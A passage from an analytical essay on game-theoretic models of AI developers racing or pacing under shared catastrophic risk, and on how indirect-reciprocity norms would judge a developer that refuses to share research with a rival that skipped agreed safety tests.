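When both developers race, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β, which is 1. When both pace, it grows at *g*(α − β), which is 0.5. The difference is

(1 − *g*)(α − β) = (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5

This is the extra growth they get by racing together. In return they accept a risk of disaster, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the risk jumps to a constant level as soon as a developer passes the threshold, the effective hazard equals that level.

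If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the risk, and developers can't sustain permanent pacing. A second cut-off, (1 − *g*)α, equals 1 here and is the extra growth a developer gets by racing when its rival's progress stays the same. If the effective hazard is above 1, a developer that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never stops racing.

With a constant risk above the threshold, the payoffs relative to current profit are:

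| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Which pattern can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

If one unit of time is ten years, the cut-offs are disaster risks of about 5% and 10% a year. They show how much risk developers might accept for commercial reasons, but they are not estimates, and both rise in proportion to how much capability adds to profit. At a hazard of 0.3 per unit, both developers still prefer to race, even though the chance of a disaster in the first ten years is about 26%.

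### When each waits for the other

Between the cut-offs, developers no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather pace if its rival paces and race if its rival races. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* presents a similar view informally, with sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at the threshold and a rival slightly behind, at an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it slows down while the rival races throughout. Their formulas imply that the leader would get about 0.370 if it slowed down and the rival caught up and then paced alongside it. Slowing down is therefore better for the leader only if the rival also slows down after catching up.

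Reputation could matter here, even though the model leaves it out. A developer that has kept its testing promises gives its rival some reason to expect it to slow down too. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to studying this. In its model, a developer that stops can never restart, and each is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. When trust in the rival is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the developers may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational developers are unlikely to race forever. A good reputation might raise this trust without any punishment.

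*Racing to Ruin* also has an encouraging result, which Fudenberg and Koh note holds for any number of developers. Suppose everyone sees immediately when a developer stops, and everyone knows the others are rational. Once the risk outweighs what a developer could gain by advancing alone, the last one still racing would choose to stop. The others can foresee this, so each can stop without fear that its rivals will carry on.

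### Why faster safety progress and patience help

When safety progress is faster, a developer gives up less speed by pacing. It gives up half the speed of a race at *g* = 0.5 but only a tenth at *g* = 0.9. The hazard cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 therefore permits only pacing at *g* = 0.9, whereas it permitted only racing at *g* = 0.5.

This effect is limited when risk grows in proportion to the distance from safety, because fast safety progress then also slows a racing developer's move into danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

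Patience matters if risk grows during a race, because the greatest danger comes late and patient developers give it more weight. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, risk rises steadily with distance from safety. Cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard to about 1.12, above the upper cut-off, so only pacing can last. If risk is constant, patience doesn't change the cut-offs or the effective hazard.

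Patient developers aren't always safe, though. Between the cut-offs, sufficiently patient ones can earn more by taking turns to race ahead than by pacing. This exposes both to disaster, but they consider the profits worth the risk.

Developers also have to slow down early enough. A system that is already too capable for current safety methods remains dangerous during a pause, and its developer gives up growth. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the values above, two developers who are level pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or fifteen months if a unit is ten years. If safety is further behind, they race forever and disaster is eventually certain, although both would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

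### What rivals can't see

In the model so far, each developer sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. The capability affects profits and risk, and the rival sees it, only once it is deployed. During the lag, a developer can race while its rival is still pacing, and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up.

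With a constant hazard and the same values as before, the longest lags at which pacing can last are:

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | If a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | About 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | About 2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | About 6 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheater has a larger lead by the time the rival responds. When the hazard is just above the lower cut-off, even a short lag makes pacing collapse. If a unit were one year instead of ten, pacing at a hazard of 0.6 would hold only if the lag were about a month or less.

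Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting embedded evaluators, such as METR's, reveal the developers' internal progress. The evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable an unreleased model is, which is more sensitive information than whether the developer ran its tests.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped racing can sometimes make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, very slow news makes endless racing self-enforcing, because a developer that stops may fall far behind before its rival finds out. But when news travels faster, a developer loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though sufficiently fast monitoring restores it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*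 (2025) raises the related concern that verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

### Racing again is not exclusion

When rivals learn of each other's progress late, the threat of renewed racing sustains pacing between the cut-offs. Each developer paces as long as it has seen only pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else. The threat resembles a sanction, but it comes from the rival itself and works differently from exclusion by third parties.

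When the hazard is below the upper cut-off, at least, the rival races because that is its most profitable choice once the other developer is racing, rather than to enforce a rule. It doesn't need other developers to know what happened or agree on who was at fault, so it doesn't matter whether they would regard its response as a justified refusal. It also can't leave the response to someone else, because there are only two developers.

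However, a rival that retaliates by racing harms everyone, not only the defector, as does a developer that retaliates by stopping its own tests. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within ten years of the breakdown is about 59%. A single false alarm could create this risk if the developers really did race forever afterwards. Excluding a defector from joint research doesn't by itself lead anyone to move further ahead of safety.

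The threat also fails to sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. By racing, any developer can get at least the payoff from a race, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can therefore be permanent only if it is worth at least as much as a race, however complicated the threats.

Exclusion could change this by making racing less profitable. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.4, so the two would be equal if exclusion reduced the defector's payoff by about 8%. But at this hazard the two developers earn more by racing together, so neither has a commercial reason to exclude the other for racing. A developer would have a reason to do so only if it cared about the public's losses as well as its own profits.

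### Three developers and a prize

A large prize for being first can outweigh even a large shared risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period. It spends another 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A disaster at any developer destroys the stakes of all three. Otherwise, each has a business worth something and a chance at a commercial prize. A developer that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if they all finish together.

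The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the main numbers as judgments in a worked example. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of disaster. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the advantage of a head start so that this is their best choice. The figures in the top row of the table are therefore inputs to the model rather than predictions:

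| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Length of period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference through the smallest cut in total hazard that would make a developer accept another month of delay. Under a common rule, this minimum is 0.25%, because the only drawback is that the developers wait longer for their money. A racing developer ignores what the other two stand to lose from its speed, which triples the minimum to 0.75%. Delay would also set it back in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. It therefore rejects any month of delay that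 cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3%.

One careful developer can't reduce the chance of disaster much on its own. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the improvement under a common rule.

Adding developers makes the race more dangerous. With two, each spends 11% of its computing power on research and the chance of disaster is 53%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95% and the chance rises to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that in a large enough market, developers race even when reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

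*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which the shared danger no longer affects each developer's decision. A developer that expects to face the disaster whether or not it holds back may as well try to win. The paper also argues that well-designed private liability would still deter such a developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so the danger depends on whether a developer races. Much therefore depends on whether a developer's restraint can change what its rivals do.

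### Why the accord may not slow the race

Gan expects that the White House accord won't slow the race, because its controls and audits don't limit how fast developers advance. Even if a developer spends more on safety, it gains as much from speed as before.

Safer methods could lead developers to speed up. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers in the model would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster would still fall, to about 54%, but it would be about 4% under a common rule with the same share of computing power used for safety. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain by speeding up.

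Gan thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would fail as well, since each developer would gain by breaking it. This conclusion is less secure because developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't slow down on condition that their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and when the risk is high enough, this sustains pacing without a common rule. An audit that let rivals see each other's progress quickly might therefore slow the race even without a speed limit. But the accord doesn't require developers to publish their audit results, so it probably won't have this effect.

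The size of Gan's results also depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing developer accepts a month of delay that cuts the hazard by 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, no value of the head-start advantage makes developers choose the assumed 50% research share. Gan also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period and discounts later profits at only 3% a year. A company that needed its profits sooner would find it harder to accept a common rule that cut research almost to nothing for more than five years.

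### What shared risk leaves out

The September model has only two developers. With five, one could keep racing while the other four showed restraint, and the four would have to decide whether to abandon it because of a single rival. The model also has no third parties, so it can't show whether they would punish a defector.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers care only about profit. They acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm a disaster would do to society.

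Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh include joint research from which developers could exclude a defector. Gan considers a different kind of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. Nobody can then get ahead, so developers slow to the pace of a common rule. Excluding a developer from this sharing would be a mistake, because private research would give it a reason to race again.

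Exclusion from joint safety research could also weaken the shared incentive to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given, but safety would probably advance more slowly if developers stopped working on it together. If exclusion lowered *g* from 0.5 to 0.4, the lower cut-off would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. At a constant hazard of 0.55, two developers could have paced indefinitely before the exclusion but would race after it.

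## Does a developer that refuses a defector keep its good name?

Panchanathan and Boyd assumed that those who refuse to help a defector keep their good standing. Observers of a real developer may see only that it turned down a request for help, and refuse to help it in turn. Their response depends on how they judge refusals and whether they all know what the defector did.

### Three ways to judge a refusal

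Much of the theory compares three assessment rules:

| Assessment rule | Helps a party in good standing | Refuses a party in good standing | Helps a party in bad standing | Refuses a party in bad standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only on what to think of a developer that has dealt with someone in bad standing.

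In an example with three developers, A has skipped its agreed tests, and B and C know it. When A asks for help with an incident, B refuses and C helps. As before, helping lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2.

Under image scoring, observers look only at whether a developer helped, so B is now in bad standing and C is in good standing. B saved 1 by refusing A but loses help worth 2 when C refuses B, so B ends up 1 worse off than if it had helped the defector. C also loses its good standing by refusing B. Odouard and Price (2022) point out in *Tit for Tattling* that people who follow image scoring get punished for following it.

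Under simple standing, B stays in good standing after refusing to help A, because A was in bad standing. C spent 1 to help A and ends up in the same good standing as B. The Shunners in the mutual aid game judge each other in roughly this way.

Under stern judging, B stays in good standing, but C loses its good standing by helping A, the defector. If C then needs help, B can refuse without harming its own standing. If B does refuse, C ends up 3 worse off in total for having helped A.

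Whether exclusion counts as costly punishment is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how observers judge refusals. In *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) describe refusing a defector as costly under image scoring, because the refuser may get no help in the next round. If observers recognise justified refusals, the refuser loses nothing by punishing.

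Observers need more information to apply simple standing or stern judging. To judge B for refusing A, they have to know A's standing, which may depend on whom A refused and on the standing of those parties. Brandt and Sigmund thought this would take considerable mental effort. Judging developers is easier if the offence is a skipped test, because an observer then needs only A's test record, though A may have kept that record private.

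### What the leading eight have in common

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that could sustain cooperation. In each rule, an observer judges a party good or bad based on what it did, its own standing and the standing of the party it dealt with. Each of these three factors has two possible values, so there are eight situations and 256 possible assessment rules. They combined each rule with 16 ways of deciding whom to help, which gave 4,096 strategies.

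Eight of these strategies sustain cooperation and are evolutionarily stable, and researchers call them the leading eight. They include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring. Their assessment rules agree on five of the eight situations:

| Developer's own standing | What it does | Verdict under all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Helps a party in good standing | Good |
| Good or bad | Refuses a party in good standing | Bad |
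| Good | Refuses a party in bad standing | Good |

The first two rows cover two situations each. The other three situations are a developer in good standing helping a defector, a developer in bad standing helping one, and a developer in bad standing refusing one. In each of these three, the developer can end up in good or bad standing, depending on the rule, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

Under each of the leading eight rules, a developer in good standing keeps its good name when it refuses to help a defector. The rules differ on whether observers should condemn a developer that keeps helping a defector. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies all the stable rules for a community that shares one opinion of each member, allowing for various kinds of error, and its method reproduces the leading eight.

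### Image scoring and mistakes

Researchers have tried hard to make image scoring work because it is so simple. But Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that it can't support indirect reciprocity when people make mistakes, while standing can.

Brandt and Sigmund's algebra shows that, under image scoring, helping only those in good standing is never a developer's single best choice. A developer earns the same good standing whomever it helps. It should therefore help everyone, including defectors, if good standing is worth more than what it gives up by helping, and nobody if it is worth less.

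The value of good standing depends on how many others are discriminators, who help only those in good standing. When about 53% of the population are discriminators, that value equals the payoff a helper gives up, assuming the usual payoffs, a 5% chance that intended help fails and full knowledge of everyone's record. At that share, discriminators, defectors and those who help everyone all earn the same. If the share then falls by chance, defectors earn the most and take over.

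Michael Fishman found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund considered this assumption unrealistic and found that the mixture fails when players join at different times.

They also found that a stable mixture exists if players learn more about each other as they go on. Discriminators are judged on the previous round, when they knew less and so refused fewer people, but they save money on the refusals they make now. If players know a partner's record on average 90% of the time in the current round and 80% in the previous one, the mixture contains about 66% discriminators, and its members earn roughly 0.12 more than a defector in each round after the first.

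This reply preserves cooperation, but a discriminator still loses its good standing whenever it refuses a defector. It breaks even only because it gives up little by refusing. About a third of the population would also keep helping developers that skip their tests.

*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to sustain cooperation under image scoring. Its players meet both neighbours, whom they watch directly, and strangers, whom they know only by public reputation. Players who help strangers in good standing and neighbours who last helped a neighbour can keep out both defectors and unconditional helpers. This requires small neighbourhoods and a suitable balance between meeting neighbours and meeting strangers.

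Five developers that deal with each other for years are more like a neighbourhood than a crowd of strangers, so the model may suit them better than most. But the model also shows how personal experience could weaken a sanction. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that when personal experience of a neighbour conflicts with its public reputation, the most cooperative strategies overlook whichever is unfavourable. A developer that did this would keep sharing with a defector that had always been a good research partner.

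### When developers disagree about who defected

The leading eight were stable because everyone held the same opinion of each player. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) modeled players who form their own opinions. Each of 50 players saw 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of what it saw. A player who received help gained five times what the helper gave up. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always help, or always refuse, and they tended to copy those who earned more.

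| Strategy available | Share of the time players used it | Share of the time they always refused |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | 11% |
| L1 (no common name) | 30% | 66% |
| Staying | 24% | 70% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 99% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 100% |

Two others did about as badly as simple standing. Players used the eighth, judging, half the time, but they came to think badly of everyone and never helped.

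A single mistake can do this much damage because it changes how observers interpret later actions. Suppose B misreads a report and wrongly believes that A skipped its tests, so B refuses A. C knows that A ran the tests, so it sees B refuse a developer in good standing and thinks worse of B. When C later refuses B, B still believes its refusal of A was justified and thinks worse of C, even though neither B nor C has broken a promise.

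Hilbe and colleagues find that some of the leading eight strategies always recover from one such disagreement. Stern judging is one of the two least likely to recover and one of the two slowest. Players who use it end up with opinions no better than random.

Another weakness of simple standing and stern judging is that observers who use them think well of a party in bad standing that refuses another party in bad standing. In a population with many defectors, the defectors can therefore improve their reputations by refusing each other. When a third of the players always refused, observers using simple standing thought well of 31% of these defectors on average, and observers using stern judging thought well of 50%. Two developers that had skipped their tests could likewise regain good standing by excluding each other. An agreement could prevent this by restoring a defector's standing only after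 it runs the tests it missed.

Consistent standing does better. Under this norm, as under stern judging, a player in good standing has to refuse a defector to keep its standing, but two players in bad standing are expected to help each other. Even so, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

These simulations are probably too pessimistic about developers, because the players never discuss what they saw. Five companies can ask each other why one of them refused to share. Hilbe and colleagues say that rules that fail with private information may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss that information. However, developers have reason to lie, unlike the observers in the model.

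### How much agreement a refuser needs

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) found that the stability of cooperation depends on how closely people's opinions match. A developer that thinks a rival has defected has to consider how likely an observer is to agree.

Under simple standing, refusing the rival saves 1. If the observer thinks the rival is in good standing, the refuser loses its own good standing and with it help worth 2. Refusing therefore pays if the observer agrees more than half the time. Under stern judging, helping is also risky, because an observer who agrees that the rival defected will condemn the helper. Refusing then pays at a lower level of agreement. Leaving out errors of assessment, Murase and Hilbe's conditions imply:

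| Assessment rule | Refuse an apparent defector if an observer agrees more than | Help a rival in apparent good standing if an observer agrees more than |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Never refuse | Always help |
| Simple standing | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Stern judging | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |

Both conditions have to hold, or developers will do better by treating everyone alike. They can't both hold if opinions are independent. Suppose 90% of all opinions are favourable. Even if B has a low opinion of A, C's opinion of A is still 90% likely to be favourable, so B would be making a mistake by refusing to help A. If only 40% of opinions were favourable, B could safely refuse A, but helping anyone would no longer be worthwhile. Murase and Hilbe prove more generally that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

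Simple standing can be stable if everyone watches the same events, but when errors are rare, help has to be worth between one and about two times what the helper gives up. The upper limit arises because bad opinions in such a population come from mistakes, so if one player thinks badly of another, there is only an even chance that a third player agrees. Refusing someone therefore risks losing help from others, and nobody wants to take that risk when help is very valuable.

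The running example, with a ratio of exactly 2, is at the upper limit. In the mutual aid game, more valuable joint research makes exclusion a stronger threat. Here it also makes developers more reluctant to carry out the threat, unless they are confident that the others know about the offence. Developers should be more confident that others know about a well-documented skipped test than about the mistakes in the model.

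Stern judging needs more communication. If observers get 2% of their assessments wrong, Murase and Hilbe's formulas imply that when one observer has a good opinion of a player, others must share it at least 76% of the time. At that level of agreement, only about 67% of opinions are favourable, and players help each other only about 67% of the time. Raising both figures to 95% would take more than 98% agreement.

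Gossip or a public body can help people agree on one another's reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares Ohtsuki and Iwasa's shared reputations to having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns their standing. Embedded evaluators that publish their findings could fill part of this role for developers.

### One developer that missed the news

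Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, distinguish gaps in what people observe from gaps in what they know about others' reputations. Gaps in knowledge of reputations can hurt a developer even when everyone sees what it did.

Suppose A has skipped its tests and B publicly refuses to share research with it. The other three developers see the refusal and judge it by simple standing. Each has a 20% chance of not knowing about the skipped tests, independently of the others. The chance that all three know is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. So there is about a 49% chance that at least one doesn't know and wrongly judges B's refusal to be unjustified.

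| Chance that each observer doesn't know | Chance that at least one of three misjudges the refuser |
|---|---|
| 20% | 49% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 6% |

B may still gain by refusing the defector, since each observing developer is 80% likely to agree with B. But about half the time, at least one of them will think B has stopped cooperating for no reason. If that developer then refuses to cooperate with B, those who know the facts will think worse of that developer too.

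Now suppose the three learn about tests from the same public report, which appears 80% of the time. Either all of them know or none do, but the average number uninformed is still 0.6. B can now read the report too, so if it waits for publication before refusing A, nobody misjudges it.

While B waits, A keeps receiving joint research. If the report never appears, B must either keep sharing with a company it knows is a defector or refuse and risk its own reputation.

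### A consortium with one defector

In a shared project, B and C can't refuse to help A without also refusing to help each other. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* models such projects mainly with groups of three. Each member can contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by *R* and divided equally. There are 656 combinations of assessment rule and strategy that keep cooperation stable when *R* is 2. The 128 that follow "all good, help; one bad, halt" have the highest payoffs, more than 91% of the maximum. Only these 128 remain stable when *R* falls to 1.1.

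Under all 128 rules, a member in good standing can stop contributing without losing that standing when exactly one of its two partners is in bad standing. As with the leading eight, the rules differ on whether a member that continues to contribute loses its good standing.

Suppose A, B and C share a project with *R* = 2, and A contributes nothing:

| What B and C do | Payoff to A | Payoff to each of B and C |
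|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Continue without A | 0 | 1 |

Halting the project deprives A of 1.33, but B and C also lose 0.33 each. They would do much better to expel A and continue as a pair, assuming the project is just as productive with two members. The model doesn't allow this, because it draws each group at random. A real consortium could write expulsion into its founding agreement, so that its members would not have to choose between keeping a defector and shutting down the project.

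Under 12 of the 128 combinations, groups can also get stuck in bad standing. If the share of players in good standing is below a tipping point, almost everyone ends up in bad standing and cooperation collapses, whereas above it nearly everyone regains good standing after a mistake. This tipping point exists when players in bad standing have little or no chance to recover and observers wrongly assign bad standing much more often than good.

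A consortium should give a defector a realistic way to regain its good standing, such as running the missed test and letting an evaluator check the result. It should also verify accusations before acting on them. The lifetime ban in the mutual aid game would be dangerous in a group project if false accusations were common.

### How people and language models judge refusals

Hilbe and colleagues describe experimental evidence that some participants always refuse to help, some always help, and others use more complex rules that take account of the circumstances. So a developer can't assume that every observer will excuse its refusal to help a defector, even if they all know the facts.

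This variety may be a normal result of indirect reciprocity. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) find only two stable sets of outcomes with cooperation. Both contain a mixture of strategies and require some players who consider whom a party refused as well as whether it refused. So a developer that refuses a defector needs some observers to recognise that the refusal was justified, but it may not need all of them to.

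Discussion can bring judgments closer together. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip greatly changed participants' beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all witnessed the same events. Gossip could also damage the reputation of a developer that refused a defector, if the defector told its side first.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* also tests two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers described the three-player game and asked each model to approve or disapprove of a player's action, repeating each situation 50 times. They labelled the actions X and Y so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the answers. Both models judged much like image scorers, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals in almost every situation.

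The researchers then told the models either what the leading eight have in common or that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders. This made the models more willing to approve of a refusal, especially when both partners were in bad standing. When only one partner was in bad standing, they still approved in only a minority of runs. Newer models may do better, but a developer that used a model like these to summarise its rivals' conduct could be misled about who had behaved badly.

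### What the refuser would have to publish

Even someone who knows that A skipped its tests can't be sure why B refused to share with it. Refusing saves B money and may also weaken a competitor, so a purely selfish company might do the same and call it a sanction. B therefore has to show both that A broke the agreement and that B would otherwise have shared with A.

Telling each developer privately about the skipped test may not be enough. Murase and Hilbe cite a model by Dalkiran and colleagues in which a group can punish an offence only if it is common *p*-belief, which roughly means that everyone thinks it likely enough that the offence occurred, that the others think so too, and so on. If C knows about the skipped test but doubts that the others do, it may hesitate to support B. A public statement addresses this doubt because each developer knows that the others can read it too.

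The models suggest what such a statement should contain:

| What B publishes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The test A agreed to run, the deadline and evidence that A missed it | Did A break the agreement? |
| B's own record on the same test | Is B in good standing itself? |
| What B will withhold, and from what date | Which refusals are part of the sanction? |
| What A must do before B resumes sharing | Does B want A to run the test, or just to fall behind? |

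The evidence should come from an evaluator if possible, because B has an interest in the result. B can confirm that a test, such as one for biological weapons risks, is missing without publishing the test's contents. B's own record also matters, because the leading eight norms all protect refusers in good standing but differ on those in bad standing. If B had skipped the same test, observers would have good reason to suspect its motives.

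The statement would be more convincing if B had announced the policy before anyone missed a test, because B would have committed itself without knowing whether the defector would be its strongest competitor or its favourite research partner. B's later conduct is probably better evidence than anything it writes. If B resumes sharing as soon as A runs the test, or excludes a close partner for the same offence, rivalry becomes a much less likely explanation for its refusal.

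Developers also need a reason to make these accusations honestly. Odouard and Price study how reports about reputation can stay truthful when people can lie. In their solution, third parties who witness an interaction judge both whether the participants cooperate and whether they report on it truthfully. Someone who lies or withholds a report loses good standing, just as someone who wrongly refuses to help does. Under a similar rule, B would lose its own access to joint research if an evaluator found that A had run the test B accused it of skipping. C would also lose access if it knew that A had skipped the test but didn't report it.

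## Does the second-order free-rider problem return?

A developer can keep its good reputation by refusing to help a defector and still end up worse off than one that left this to others. This can't happen in the mutual aid game, because refusing saves resources and everyone learns without effort who defected. Both assumptions are open to challenge, and so is the game's list of strategies.

### A developer that tests but never shares

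In a 2005 comment, the political scientist James Fowler objected that the mutual aid game leaves out members who contribute to the collective action and then give no aid. A developer of this type would run the agreed tests, accept joint research whenever it needed some, and never provide any. If this type did better than Shunners, it would replace them, and soon there would be no joint research to withhold as a sanction.

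In a reply the same year, Panchanathan and Boyd pointed out that the standing rule in their original game already penalises this behaviour. A contributor that fails to help loses its good standing until it helps someone, and this type never helps anyone.

The size of the penalty depends on what observers keep track of. Suppose four developers share research and the fifth never does. With the earlier values, twenty expected rounds and no accidents, the fifth developer's choice brings it the following from joint research:

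| What costs a developer its good standing | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from never sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping tests or refusing to help | 16 | 2 |
| Skipping tests only | 16 | 32 |

In the top row, the developer that never shares gets help only if it needs it before it first refuses to help another developer. In the bottom row, it gets as much help as the others and gives none.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether observers notice a failure to share. A developer that ignores one request saves 1, but if observers notice, it loses help worth about 1.9 on average before it can restore its standing. Sharing is better only if observers notice more than about 53% of such failures.

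It may be difficult to tell whether a real developer has helped. Evaluators can check test records, but a developer asked for details of an incident can send a vague report or reply that it has nothing useful. Members of the game either help or don't, so the game has no equivalent of a useless report. Developers could reduce the problem by logging every request and letting whoever made the request rate the answer.

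Panchanathan and Boyd's argument about their own model is stronger than Fowler's. Also, his free rider exploits the help others give but doesn't leave the sanctioning to them, since it refuses to help anyone, including defectors. But his objection shows that developers need a record of who shared as well as who tested.

### Paying to find out who skipped the tests

Someone has to pay the people who keep these records. Suppose checking on all five developers costs 1.5 a round, or 0.3 each. If one developer stops paying and the other four cover its share, it saves 0.3 every round and can still read the same findings and exclude the same defectors.

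Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, studied this problem in a large population. A single assessment system watches every interaction and gives everyone the same list of good and bad reputations. There are four strategies:

| Strategy | Whom it helps | Pays for the assessment system? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying discriminator | Those with a good reputation | Yes |
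| Evading discriminator | Those with a good reputation | No |
| Cooperator | Everyone | No |
| Defector | Nobody | No |

Discriminators who pay for the reputation system and those who evade the fee treat others identically, so they have equally good reputations and receive equal help. Payers always end up worse off by the amount of the fee, so evaders replace them, however small the fee is and whichever assessment rule the population uses. Once nobody pays, the system shuts down, discriminators can no longer tell whom to refuse, and cooperation collapses. Sasaki and colleagues credit Suzuki and Kimura with showing this in 2013.

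This is a second-order free-rider problem, even though refusing a defector still saves money. The free riders refuse defectors too, but they leave others to pay for the information that refusal depends on.

The remedy borrows from pool punishment, in which members pay before anyone knows who will offend. Each round begins with a payment into a central account, much like an automatic utility bill. Anyone who doesn't pay gets what Sasaki and colleagues call a "nasty" image, and discriminators then help only those who have both paid and behaved well. A population of paying discriminators can keep out small numbers of the other types if

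((1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*)) × (*b* − *c*) > *k*

Here *k* is the fee per round, *b* is what help is worth to the receiver, *c* is what the giver loses by helping, and *e* is the chance that intended help fails by accident. The left side is what a member in good standing gains on average from giving and receiving help. Accidents reduce this gain by preventing some help and by damaging the reputations of members who meant to give it.

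If help costs 1 and is worth 2, and 5% of it fails, members will pay a fee of up to about 0.9 a round. The 0.3 in the example is well below this limit. As in the mutual aid game, however, cooperation develops only if enough members cooperate at the start. In an illustration with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1, *e* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.3, about 61.5% of the possible starting mixtures led to a population of payers, and the rest led to defectors and evaders.

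The remedy seems practical because payment is easy to check. An expert may need weeks to establish whether a developer properly tested its model for biological weapons risks, but a bank record shows whether the developer paid its share of the expert's salary. Developers would still have to enforce payment by withholding research from non-payers, since they can't stop them from reading a published audit.

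A version of the problem remains one level up, because some discriminators may pay their own fee but still help well-behaved members who haven't paid. While everyone is paying, these discriminators do exactly as well as stricter members, so they could become common by chance and make it safe to stop paying. Preliminary results suggest that occasional mistakes in the payment stage give stricter members an advantage, much as accidents favour Shunners in the mutual aid game, but Sasaki and colleagues left the full analysis for later.

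In a group of five, unlike in a large population, each developer may also be too important to free-ride. If the evaluators couldn't continue without its contribution of 0.3, a developer that withdrew would lose the whole system, including the research the system made possible.

### When excluding a defector has a price

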